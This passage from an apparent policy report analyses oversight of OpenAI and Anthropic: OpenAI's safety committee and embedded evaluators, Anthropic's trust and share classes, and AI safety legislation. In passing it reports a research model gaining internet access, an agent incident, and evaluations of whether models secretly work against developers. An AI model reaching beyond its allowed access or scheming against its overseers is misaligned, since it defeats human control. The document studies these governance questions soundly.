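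In the second, broader pause, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Frontier training has since run without a live internet connection, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to set out structured evidence of safety before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward.

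Public sources don't seem to show whether the SSC, the full board or management ordered the autumn pause. If the committee gave the order, this was by far its most expensive known intervention, and the company obeyed. If managers acted alone, the pause shows that they can be cautious without an order, which is welcome, but it doesn't show whether anyone could have made them stop. An overseer can also influence such a decision without giving an order, because managers who expect a veto may act first.

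### A letter from three dismissed researchers

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They wrote to the Safety and Security Committee and two other advisory groups at the company. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking information to the press about models that would be harder to monitor. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluation group, during the Hugging Face investigation. He and Balesni say they followed the company's rules on outside contacts at the time. Wang describes opening an executive's email by accident and reporting it within minutes.

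The letter gives one side of an employment dispute, and outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair. Its argument about oversight does not depend on that. The three say that colleagues are now afraid to speak, because conduct that seemed normal one month led to dismissal the next. They ask OpenAI to do three things:

- keep its promise to bring outside auditors into the company;
- avoid building models whose reasoning people cannot monitor;
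- set clear rules for how staff may work with outside safety groups.

The SSC learns about models from management's briefings and from its contact with the safety teams, and that contact will be less useful if employees are frightened. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, periodic inspections failed to change anything, and the information that mattered came later from engineers on the night shift. OpenAI's agreement with California does not require it to report when it dismisses the people who keep the committee informed.

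The company's annual report on its mission could answer several of these questions. Not For Private Gain asked that it cover what the SSC knew before the Hugging Face incident, when the committee has delayed models, what staff it has and how OpenAI defines "safety and security". The first year under the agreement ended in late October 2026, and no report seems to have appeared by early December. The agreement requires reports "at least annually" but sets no date, and a report covering only the nonprofit's grants might still meet the requirement.

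### Outside evaluators with limited access

Outsiders may learn more from independent evaluators whom OpenAI lets in. On 12 September, Altman promised such evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. Ten days later, OpenAI published four priorities and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

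Two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, had already investigated how the AI agents behaved in the Hugging Face incident and published their findings in August. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read models' reasoning did not run on the tests involved.

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. METR recently helped stress-test OpenAI's monitoring systems, and the two have provisionally agreed on another test. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research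 has the most ambitious task. It will send six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms at length. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers should be able to see where the company withheld help, though not always why.

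Critics thought the programme fell well short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's commitment.

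The dispute intensified within three weeks. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. Researchers at Nightingale told EconoTimes that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding (*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

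Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before the pilot began, warned that such programmes may achieve little if evaluators lack access or if their findings have little influence on real decisions. The SSC could help with both problems. It has a right of approval over the company's safety practices and can require measures to reduce risk, presumably including wider access for an assessor. It could also refuse to approve a model until Apollo had finished its work. The evaluators have no such authority, but they would supply the full-time expertise that the committee appears to lack.

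## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Trust influences the company through the directors it elects, whereas OpenAI's SSC can rule on a release. Anthropic wrote an early version of the Trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its investment documents in 2021. The committee was not due to elect any directors until 2023, so in the meantime the company had lawyers look for weaknesses in the design.

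In the 2023 version, the trustees' voting rights come from a special class of shares, Class T. Under the original schedule, as Morley and colleagues describe it, the Trust would elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years. It also gave investors from the 2023 funding round onwards a board seat of their own.

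Anthropic said it started slowly because it wanted room to correct an experimental structure and thought a young company works better with few people to consult. It expected the trustees to intervene in extreme events rather than everyday business, and to make sure that leaders had a reason to test future models for catastrophic risks even if competitors released theirs first.

Directors who know that the trustees can remove them may take safety more seriously, so the trustees may never need to remove anyone. This makes the Trust hard to judge from outside, because its public record can look the same whether it works well or does nothing.

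### A majority that lasted five weeks

On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had joined its board and that directors appointed by the Trust were now a majority. This was well over a year before the deadline. But on 22 May Jay Kreps, an earlier Trust appointee, stepped down. Ewan Kingston, a scholar of business ethics, counted three remaining directors elected by the Trust and three elected by stockholders.

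The Trust's majority lasted 38 days, and the seat was still empty on 7 October, when loops described the company's charter. Under that charter, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie on the board unless he had a conflict of interest. For at least four and a half months after the Trust lost its majority, an evenly split board would therefore have left the decision to Amodei, the person the Trust was most supposed to check.

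There is no sign that the board ever split this way. Finding a good director can take months, especially just before a stock market listing, but only the trustees could fill the seat.

Outsiders also had trouble working out which directors the Trust had appointed. When Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, joined the board in February, Anthropic did not say who had appointed him. In the post, loops inferred by elimination that the Trust had. Kingston thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, as a Trust appointee.

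### Who votes on what after the listing

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 with five classes of shares. Public investors bought Class A, which has one vote per share. Class N has the same claim on profits but generally no vote, and mostly belongs to business partners such as Amazon and Google. The other three classes give their holders power but no financial rights: Class T for the Trust, Class F for the founders and Class E for other employees.

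Anthropic has only one Class F share, which belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that this share always carries 50.1% of the general vote, however many other shares Anthropic issues, and that it votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares if a majority of the founders cannot agree. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026).

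The general vote elects three of the seven directors, so the founders can fill those seats alone. The Trust elects the other four, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*, which draws on the final prospectus. The trustees nominate one of these four but can neither appoint nor remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders are expected to control that committee, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*.

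The trustees therefore have a free choice of three directors, the same number as the founders.

Suppose the trustees conclude that Anthropic is about to release a dangerous model and that the board will not stop it. They can replace three directors with people who share their view. If the founders' three directors disagree, the seventh director decides. The trustees cannot replace that director over the founders' objection, and the founders cannot install their own choice because the nomination belongs to the Trust. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, likewise told Ortutay that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority."

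An empty seventh seat would favour the founders if the chief executive kept his tie-breaking vote after the listing. A committee could keep the seat empty by rejecting every nominee. Nobody has suggested that the founders plan to do this, but the trustees would be bargaining with founders who had the power to do it.

Nasdaq's rules allow the arrangement because Anthropic counts as a "controlled company", meaning that a single holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Such companies do not need the independent nominating committee that most listed companies must have.

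| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Electing and removing three directors | The Trust |
| Electing and removing a fourth | The Trust, with the nominating committee's consent |
| Electing the other three | The general vote, in which the founders have 50.1% |
| Choosing new trustees | The sitting trustees by majority vote, after notice to the nominating committee |
| Strategy and daily management, including releases | Managers, under the board's supervision |
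| Certain limited matters | Employees vote through Class E |
| Changing the Trust against the trustees' wishes | A supermajority of stockholders in the 2023 design; founders and employees together on one reading of the 2026 filing |

### Changing or ending the Trust

The last row of the table is the least certain. In 2023, Morley and colleagues described three ways to make an important change to the Trust. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on it. The trustees and the directors could also agree on it, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, so that route should now be closed. Finally, a supermajority of stockholders could act without the trustees, and the supermajority required was to grow as the Trust gained power.

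Reports before the listing put the final threshold at 85% of voting power. If that threshold applied to today's general vote, nobody could change the Trust without the founders, who hold more than the 15% needed to block a change. To change it themselves, the founders would need another 34.9 percentage points from the Class A shares, or about 70% of those shares' votes. They own some Class A shares, so they would need somewhat less than that from other holders.

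The charter in force shortly before the listing contained no such override, according to loops. It allowed the Trust's special share to become an ordinary one only if the Trust and a supermajority of several other classes agreed. The override must therefore have been in the unpublished trust agreement.

Mowshowitz reads the October filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the Trust, which would explain why Anthropic created a class of shares for employees. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes Class E as voting on "specified protections", which may well include the Trust's powers. But Mowshowitz's summary does not give the majority that each group would need, and the Trust would be much better protected if an override needed nine-tenths of employees rather than half.

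If Mowshowitz is right, the power to abolish the Trust has passed from outside investors to insiders. That is welcome if the danger is impatient shareholders, but much less so if it is a popular chief executive. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave to bring Sam Altman back in 2023, whereas Anthropic's employees could vote to abolish the Trust.

Defenders of the Trust can answer that employees are a real obstacle to founders who want to abolish it. Many employees probably joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety, and the founders would have to explain the decision to them. But employees also own shares, and a dispute with trustees who wanted to delay an important model would affect the value of those shares.

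There is a respectable argument for having some override, because a company that can never remove its trustees has no protection if they are foolish. Jesse Fried, a law professor, gave Fortune (2026) the example of Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream maker with an independent board that its owner, Unilever, could not easily remove. After that board decided to stop sales in Israeli settlements, seven American states sold almost $1 billion of Unilever holdings from their pension funds. Fried called the structure "an ill-considered arrangement". But at Anthropic, the people who hold half of the override also run the company, so it protects them from good trustees too.

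### What the trustees are told and what they have done

The trustees have a right to advance notice of certain actions. Examples from the charter include transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. Notice gives the trustees time to press their directors to object. The right is narrower than it may appear, because transferring a model to another organization is different from releasing it to customers. Anthropic's 2023 account of the Trust describes no requirement that managers refer a release to the trustees, or even to the full board.

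The trustees also receive regular safety briefings. They can ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports, which describe the dangers of its models. They also approve the choice of reviewer, which makes it harder for the company to pick a lenient one.

Accounts differ on whether the trustees can block decisions themselves. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions under rules that Anthropic had not disclosed. Four days later, Anthropic filed its prospectus, which, according to Popular AI, states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. The prospectus is the better evidence because Anthropic is legally liable for its contents. The trustees might still have a veto over changes to their own rights, which would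 fit both accounts.

Anthropic (2026) described the Trust more generously when the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke joined in July 2026, calling it "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". That is true only in the sense that the trustees can change some of the directors if they dislike what the company develops and deploys.

The trustees reportedly advised Anthropic on its decision to limit the release of Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. This is the best example of the Trust taking part in a decision about a particular model. But it is weak evidence of power, because advisers give up nothing by urging caution and Anthropic may already have decided. A case in which the trustees and managers disagreed and the trustees prevailed would be more informative.

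The trustees also had a part in the 2026 revisions of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the 2024 version, the board approved changes in consultation with the Trust. Consultation lets the trustees object before a safeguard is removed, but the board can go ahead anyway. A trustee who objected strongly would have to decide whether one weakened promise was worth removing a director over. Most people would let it pass, so a series of small revisions could change the policy a great deal without the Trust ever acting.

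#### The trustees themselves

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Two had a professional background in the dangers of advanced AI: Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's SSC, and Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research organization. Only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remains from that group.

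The other three current trustees are Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October 2026. The fifth seat was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that Stubbs filled one of two open seats, so the Trust had only three members for some weeks before he joined.

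Kingston worries that none of the trustees specializes in the risk of people losing control of AI. Mowshowitz similarly thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The criticism also applies to the directors the Trust has chosen, who are mostly known for running large companies.

This point can be overstated. Bernanke endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, so he has at least taken that worry seriously. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government on national security. People who have run a central bank or a science faculty may also be better at resisting a determined chief executive than a young AI researcher whose friends work at the company. But someone has to recognize that a test result is alarming before the trustees can stand up to the company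 over it, and a person who can do that would be a good choice for the empty seat.

In January, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, to the Trust. In August he left the Trust to become the company's first chief global affairs officer, working for the leaders he had overseen as a trustee.

Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced him as a trustee, but his successors may learn from his move that a trustee can go on to work for the company. The trustees own no shares, which removes one reason to please the company, but a trustee who would like a senior position there has another. A waiting period of a year or two before taking such a job would help, and governments commonly impose one on departing officials.

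Cuéllar's new title suggests that he will deal with governments. Lawmakers may then hear about Anthropic's internal oversight from someone who used to be part of it. He could explain its limits to them, which would improve the laws they write. He would also be an unusually persuasive witness if the company wanted to argue that the Trust made a law unnecessary. There is no evidence that he has done either.

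### Who can check the trustees

OpenAI's nonprofit answers to two attorneys general because it is a charity. Anthropic's Trust is a "purpose trust", which has no particular beneficiaries and exists to pursue a stated aim, in this case the same aim as the company's. Morley and colleagues write that the company can enforce the trust agreement in court, as can groups of stockholders who have owned enough shares for long enough. They mention no public authority with that power.

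This is a strange group of enforcers for a body that is supposed to protect the public. The company or its investors could ask a court to decide whether overly strict trustees had overstepped, but most of the people with the right to sue over leniency would be profiting from it. A state could not build on the Trust as California built on OpenAI's SSC without first passing a law that gave the Trust a role.

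In early October, loops urged Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a voting agreement to which the Trust appears to be a party. The voting agreement could matter as much as the trust agreement because it might require the trustees to appoint directors in a certain way. Anthropic presented the Trust as an experiment and wrote in 2023 that "we are empiricists and want to see how it works." That makes secrecy especially awkward, because outsiders cannot learn much from an experiment without knowing its rules.

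The listing helped somewhat. Securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe who controls it, and most of what outsiders now know about the seventh director, the founders' share and the limits of the Trust's authority comes from Anthropic's required filings. Gadinis expects the flow of information to continue, partly because investors will keep asking questions. Here, outside regulation clearly strengthens scrutiny of an embedded body. But securities law protects investors, who are entitled to know what might affect the value of their shares, and that may not include a near miss in a safety test.

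### Pressure from shareholders and lenders

The listing left ordinary shareholders with very little power. They cannot elect a director against the founders' wishes, and Anthropic warns in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Before the listing, Anthropic's private investors elected one of the seven directors through their preferred shares. Now the founders can fill all three seats that the Trust does not.

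Amazon and Google owned 14.6% and 13.4% of the company after the offering, according to Zinner, but their Class N shares carry no general vote. If they sell to unrelated buyers, the shares become Class A, but all Class A shares together carry only 49.9% of the vote.

This seems to have been the purpose. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* attributes the plan for extra votes to a wish to protect the founders from outside shareholders. Its sources for this are two unnamed people, but the explanation is consistent with what the structure does.

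A hostile takeover of Anthropic would be especially hard. Gadinis gives the example of Twitter, whose directors could hardly refuse Elon Musk's high offer in 2022, whatever they thought of him as an owner. Anthropic's directors have more room to refuse because the company is a public benefit corporation. A bidder would also need the founders' support, and the Trust would still elect its directors after the sale.

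So the critics' prediction that embedded bodies give way to investors does not fit Anthropic well, at least if "investors" means people who bought shares on the stock market. The founders are investors too. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* puts Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%, a figure from one unnamed person close to the company. The filing lists about 240 million shares for each co-founder and equates 846.8 million shares with about 5% of Anthropic, so each founder owns roughly 1.4%.

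At the offer price of $83, each founder's stake is worth about $20 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of it, which would leave about $4 billion each. They may be entirely sincere about safety, and people who wanted only money would not make such a pledge. But with $20 billion each in one company, they have a financial interest that the trustees do not, and the share structure protects them from everyone except the trustees.

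Contracts can also put financial pressure on a company. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A long delay to a model could make such a target harder to reach. Other suppliers have rights if Anthropic doesn't pay its rent for computing equipment. Zinner rightly points out that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to influence the company.

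Anthropic could easily afford a short delay. It kept about $117 billion from the share sales, and Mowshowitz found that it already had $131 billion on hand. Zinner puts the contractual payments due in the year after September 2026 at $70.7 billion, which the company could cover about three and a half times over without selling anything. If managers said that a two-month pause would ruin Anthropic, the trustees could use the prospectus to show that they were wrong.

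A long slowdown is different because Anthropic has total commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, and at that rate the commitments equal more than 13 years of revenue. They extend over many years, but the company can meet them only if it keeps growing quickly. Signing those contracts may have limited the trustees' freedom more than anything in the share structure. The decision was presumably a matter of strategy, on which the trustees have no authority.

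Shareholders may also gain power later. If the founders split over how to vote, the Class A holders decide how the founders' share is counted. Once enough founders have left, that share ends and the public elects three directors, while the Trust's share does not expire. Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust will run Anthropic from then on. The Trust would certainly matter more than it does now, but it would also face outside shareholders with real votes for the first time.

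### Pressure from rivals

No share structure can protect Anthropic from competition. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell whom Ortutay interviewed, asks whether American developers will loosen their safeguards as competition from less restricted Chinese models grows. She expects the test to come when "the question of public benefit becomes costly".

In Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, Anthropic will not slow frontier model development alone. It would host embedded evaluators on its own, but would take the other steps in what it calls "pacing the frontier" only if the whole industry did. According to the filing, Anthropic also plans to use AI to build better AI faster, and expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

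American law requires a majority of a company's directors to sign such a filing. The founders and stockholders had only three seats, so at least one director elected by the Trust must have signed. That director may have argued for something more cautious beforehand. But the Trust's influence did not lead Anthropic to promise investors that it would slow down alone if the danger became great enough.

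This does not prove that the trustees gave in, because a trustee with no money at stake could honestly vote for faster development. Anthropic has held since the Trust began that it can make AI safer only by staying among the leaders, and the trustees have the same legal purpose as the company.

Suppose, for illustration, that the first developer to build a certain dangerous system might cause a catastrophe. The risk is 2% if Anthropic builds it first, 1% if Anthropic does so after three more months of testing, and 4% if a less careful rival builds it first. Let *q* be the chance that the rival gets there first because Anthropic waited. The risk with the delay is then 1% × (1 − *q*) + 4% × *q*, so waiting makes the world less safe if *q* is above one-third. If *q* is one-half, the risk is 2.5% with the delay and 2% without it.

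The trustees would probably have to get their estimate of *q* from managers, who follow the competition closely and also want to win it. Managers may unintentionally exaggerate both *q* and the danger posed by the rival. People at the rival company presumably do not believe that their company is twice as dangerous. If every developer had a trust like Anthropic's, and every group of trustees believed that its own company was the careful one, all of them could conscientiously vote to hurry, and the race would be as fast as before.

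A law that made the rival wait as well would change the answer. *q* would fall to nearly zero, the delay would cut Anthropic's risk from 2% to 1%, and the trustees could ask for it without fear of handing the lead to somebody worse. In this respect, the Trust needs outside regulation more than it can replace it, because removing the profit motive from the trustees' own votes gives them no control over the rival.

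## AI legislation: what developers argued and what the laws ask of internal bodies

If a law bound every developer, Anthropic's trustees would not have to worry that caution would let a less careful rival take the lead. Developers have had several chances to support such a law since 2024, and their letters, testimony and political donations are partly public. If oversight bodies inside companies deflect regulation, some company, or a legislator on its behalf, should have cited its trust or committee when arguing for a weaker bill. Hardly anyone seems to have done so. Developers argued mainly about innovation, open models and whether states should regulate AI at all.

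### The fight over SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of damage above $500 million. Early versions would also have created a new state agency and let the attorney general sue before any harm occurred.

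Anthropic wrote to Wiener in July 2024, offering to support the bill if it dropped the agency and most enforcement before harm occurred. Under its proposal, companies would design their own precautions, and a court would consider the quality of those precautions if a catastrophe followed. Wiener accepted many of the changes. In August, Dario Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic was not certain.

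OpenAI opposed the bill on the same day. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that a state law would drive engineers and companies out of California. Google and Meta also objected, and Meta was especially concerned about the bill's effect on developers who publish their models for others to modify.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology trade association CCIA, describes him as concerned that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. His veto message did not mention any developer's internal oversight.

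Anthropic's letter comes closest to deflection. Anthropic, which has an embedded body, asked for an agency and some enforcement powers to be cut from the bill, and these were later removed. It also wanted its own safety protocol to fill part of the regulatory role. But it argued that the science was too young for fixed rules and did not offer the Trust as a substitute for the agency, and it ended up closer to supporting the bill than any of its main competitors.

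### Laws built on the companies' own policies

After the veto, state legislators moved from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). California's SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto, requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter version of the same law.

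SB 53 also became milder in two important respects before it passed, as the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show. An earlier draft required yearly independent audits from 2030, but the final law requires none. That draft also protected any employee who reported a catastrophic risk, while the final law's new protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents.

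Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. It argued that the leading developers already published the kind of safety frameworks the bill required, and that a legal duty would keep them from stopping under competitive pressure. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code or a safety agreement with the federal government, which would have left OpenAI with few new duties.

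OpenAI was also in a dispute with Encode, one of three advocacy groups that the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists as sponsors of the bill. As part of its litigation with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, for communications about SB 53. Calvin called this intimidation. OpenAI replied that it wanted to know whether Musk was funding Encode, which had taken Musk's side in court. The published terms don't give the SSC a say in how the company lobbies or litigates, so the company could have a strong safety committee and still campaign aggressively against a safety law.

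New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed a similar course. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The replacement text, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies much of SB 53, leaves out the ban, and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the signing and asked Congress for a national standard.

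In the findings of the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) and the New York text, legislators explained in almost identical words why they acted. They noted that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that some companies' reporting was too patchy to protect the public. Legislators therefore cited self-regulation as a reason for a law, the opposite of what the critics predict. This fits Dana and Nadler's finding that an existing corporate practice can raise support for requiring it.

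Critics can fairly reply that turning existing practice into law lets a legislature act quickly but requires little new of the leading companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check whether a company keeps its promises, and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The advocacy group quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough." Voluntary frameworks may have helped produce a weaker law if the alternative was another attempt at SB 1047. But the veto of SB 1047 makes it more likely, at least in California, that the alternative was no law at all, in which case the frameworks helped produce the first one.

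In mid-2026, Illinois adopted SB 315, which keeps the same basic design but adds independent audits, which advocates had failed to get in the two earlier states. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the emerging state model as the basis for a national standard and called the approach "reverse federalism". Two years earlier, the company had argued that states should stay out of AI regulation.

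### Brussels and Washington

The EU's AI Act already binds developers of the most capable models, and its Code of Practice of July 2025 gives them a detailed way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, though Google warned that it could slow AI development in Europe. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Meta must still comply with the act, but *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that companies may demonstrate compliance in other ways.

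In Washington, the main dispute has been over federal preemption, meaning a national law or order that overrides state laws. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed that developers voluntarily cooperate with the federal government in exchange for relief from state rules. Google also asked for federal preemption. That May, the House of Representatives voted to block most state AI regulation for ten years.

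Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which has an embedded oversight body, opposed the moratorium in *The New York Times*. He noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety policies voluntarily, but argued that the law should require disclosure because the companies might stop as models became more powerful and the commercial stakes rose. The Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1.

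President Trump tried another route in December 2025, with an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state AI laws for three years. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that their draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

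None of this had overridden the state laws by early December 2026. Congress had passed no frontier AI statute, and the privacy group EPIC was still arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that the executive order could still lead to challenges, but also says the three similar statutes could become a national standard in practice.

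Federal preemption would make embedded bodies more important but no stronger. If Congress suspended the state laws for three years, developers' frameworks would become voluntary again in the United States. The Trust would remain because it is based on the company's own charter and contracts. California's agreement with OpenAI would probably remain too, since it is based on charity law.

#### Money in elections

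The developers and their leaders also gave money to political groups. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes strict state rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave in a personal capacity. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta put $20 million into a committee for California elections. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

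| Developer | Embedded body | SB 1047 (2024) | EU code (2025) | State laws and federal preemption (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Trust | Sought changes, then gave cautious support | Signed | Opposed the ten-year moratorium |
| OpenAI | The SSC | Opposed | Signed | Asked for relief from state laws |
| Google | None comparable | Opposed | Signed, with reservations | Asked for federal preemption |
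| Meta | None for AI safety | Opposed | Refused | Funded candidates against strict state rules |

### Did anyone cite an internal body?

There seems to be no documented case of a developer or legislator citing the Trust or the SSC as a reason for less law in the public debates over these measures. The nearest examples are OpenAI's report for the Paris summit, which presented the SSC as proof of good conduct, and the September 2026 accord, which made board committees part of a voluntary federal policy. Neither was an argument against a particular bill.

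Cases in which a company with an embedded body backed a law are easier to find. Anthropic supported SB 53 and opposed the moratorium. OpenAI endorsed the state model in 2026. In May 2023, Sam Altman's written testimony to a Senate subcommittee described how OpenAI's embedded body, the nonprofit, controlled the company, and at the hearing he proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. In May 2025, however, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

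OpenAI's changes of position are a problem for both sides of the dispute. It favoured licensing in 2023, opposed SB 1047 in 2024, sought relief from state laws in 2025 and supported those laws in 2026. It had some kind of embedded oversight body throughout, so the body's existence cannot explain the changes. The politics around the company explain them better. Once several states had similar laws, a company seeking uniform rules could get most of what it wanted by asking other states to copy them.

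The comparison between companies is weaker still, because the table includes only four, two of which have embedded bodies. Anthropic has been the most favourable to regulation, but its founders created the Trust because they already worried about the dangers of AI and the weakness of the law. The same worry could have led them to support SB 53 even without the Trust. Showing that the Trust itself mattered would require a decision in which the trustees or their directors changed the company's position on a bill, and no such decision is public.

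The record also leaves out private lobbying. Lobbyists could have told legislators in private that a company already had an internal committee, and legislators seldom explain why they did not introduce a bill. The record can therefore rule out a prominent public campaign to deflect regulation this way, but not a quiet one. It does suggest internal bodies were at most a minor theme, since opponents had no reason to hide an argument they thought would work.

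### What the laws require inside a company

The American statutes require developers to publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says a consensus is emerging on this design. California's law covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

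A framework under California's law must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, the security of unreleased models and "internal governance practices" to ensure the company follows the framework. The law does not specify those practices, so a developer could give an independent committee a veto or simply make a vice president responsible. New York's wording is slightly more demanding because it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each subject, while California's requires them to describe only how they "approach" it.

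| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Main demand on internal governance | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Internal reports of danger go to officers and directors every quarter | No required audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Governance practices that ensure the framework is followed | No required audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted in 2026, starts in 2027 | Quarterly summaries of internal reports go to officers and directors | Independent audits |
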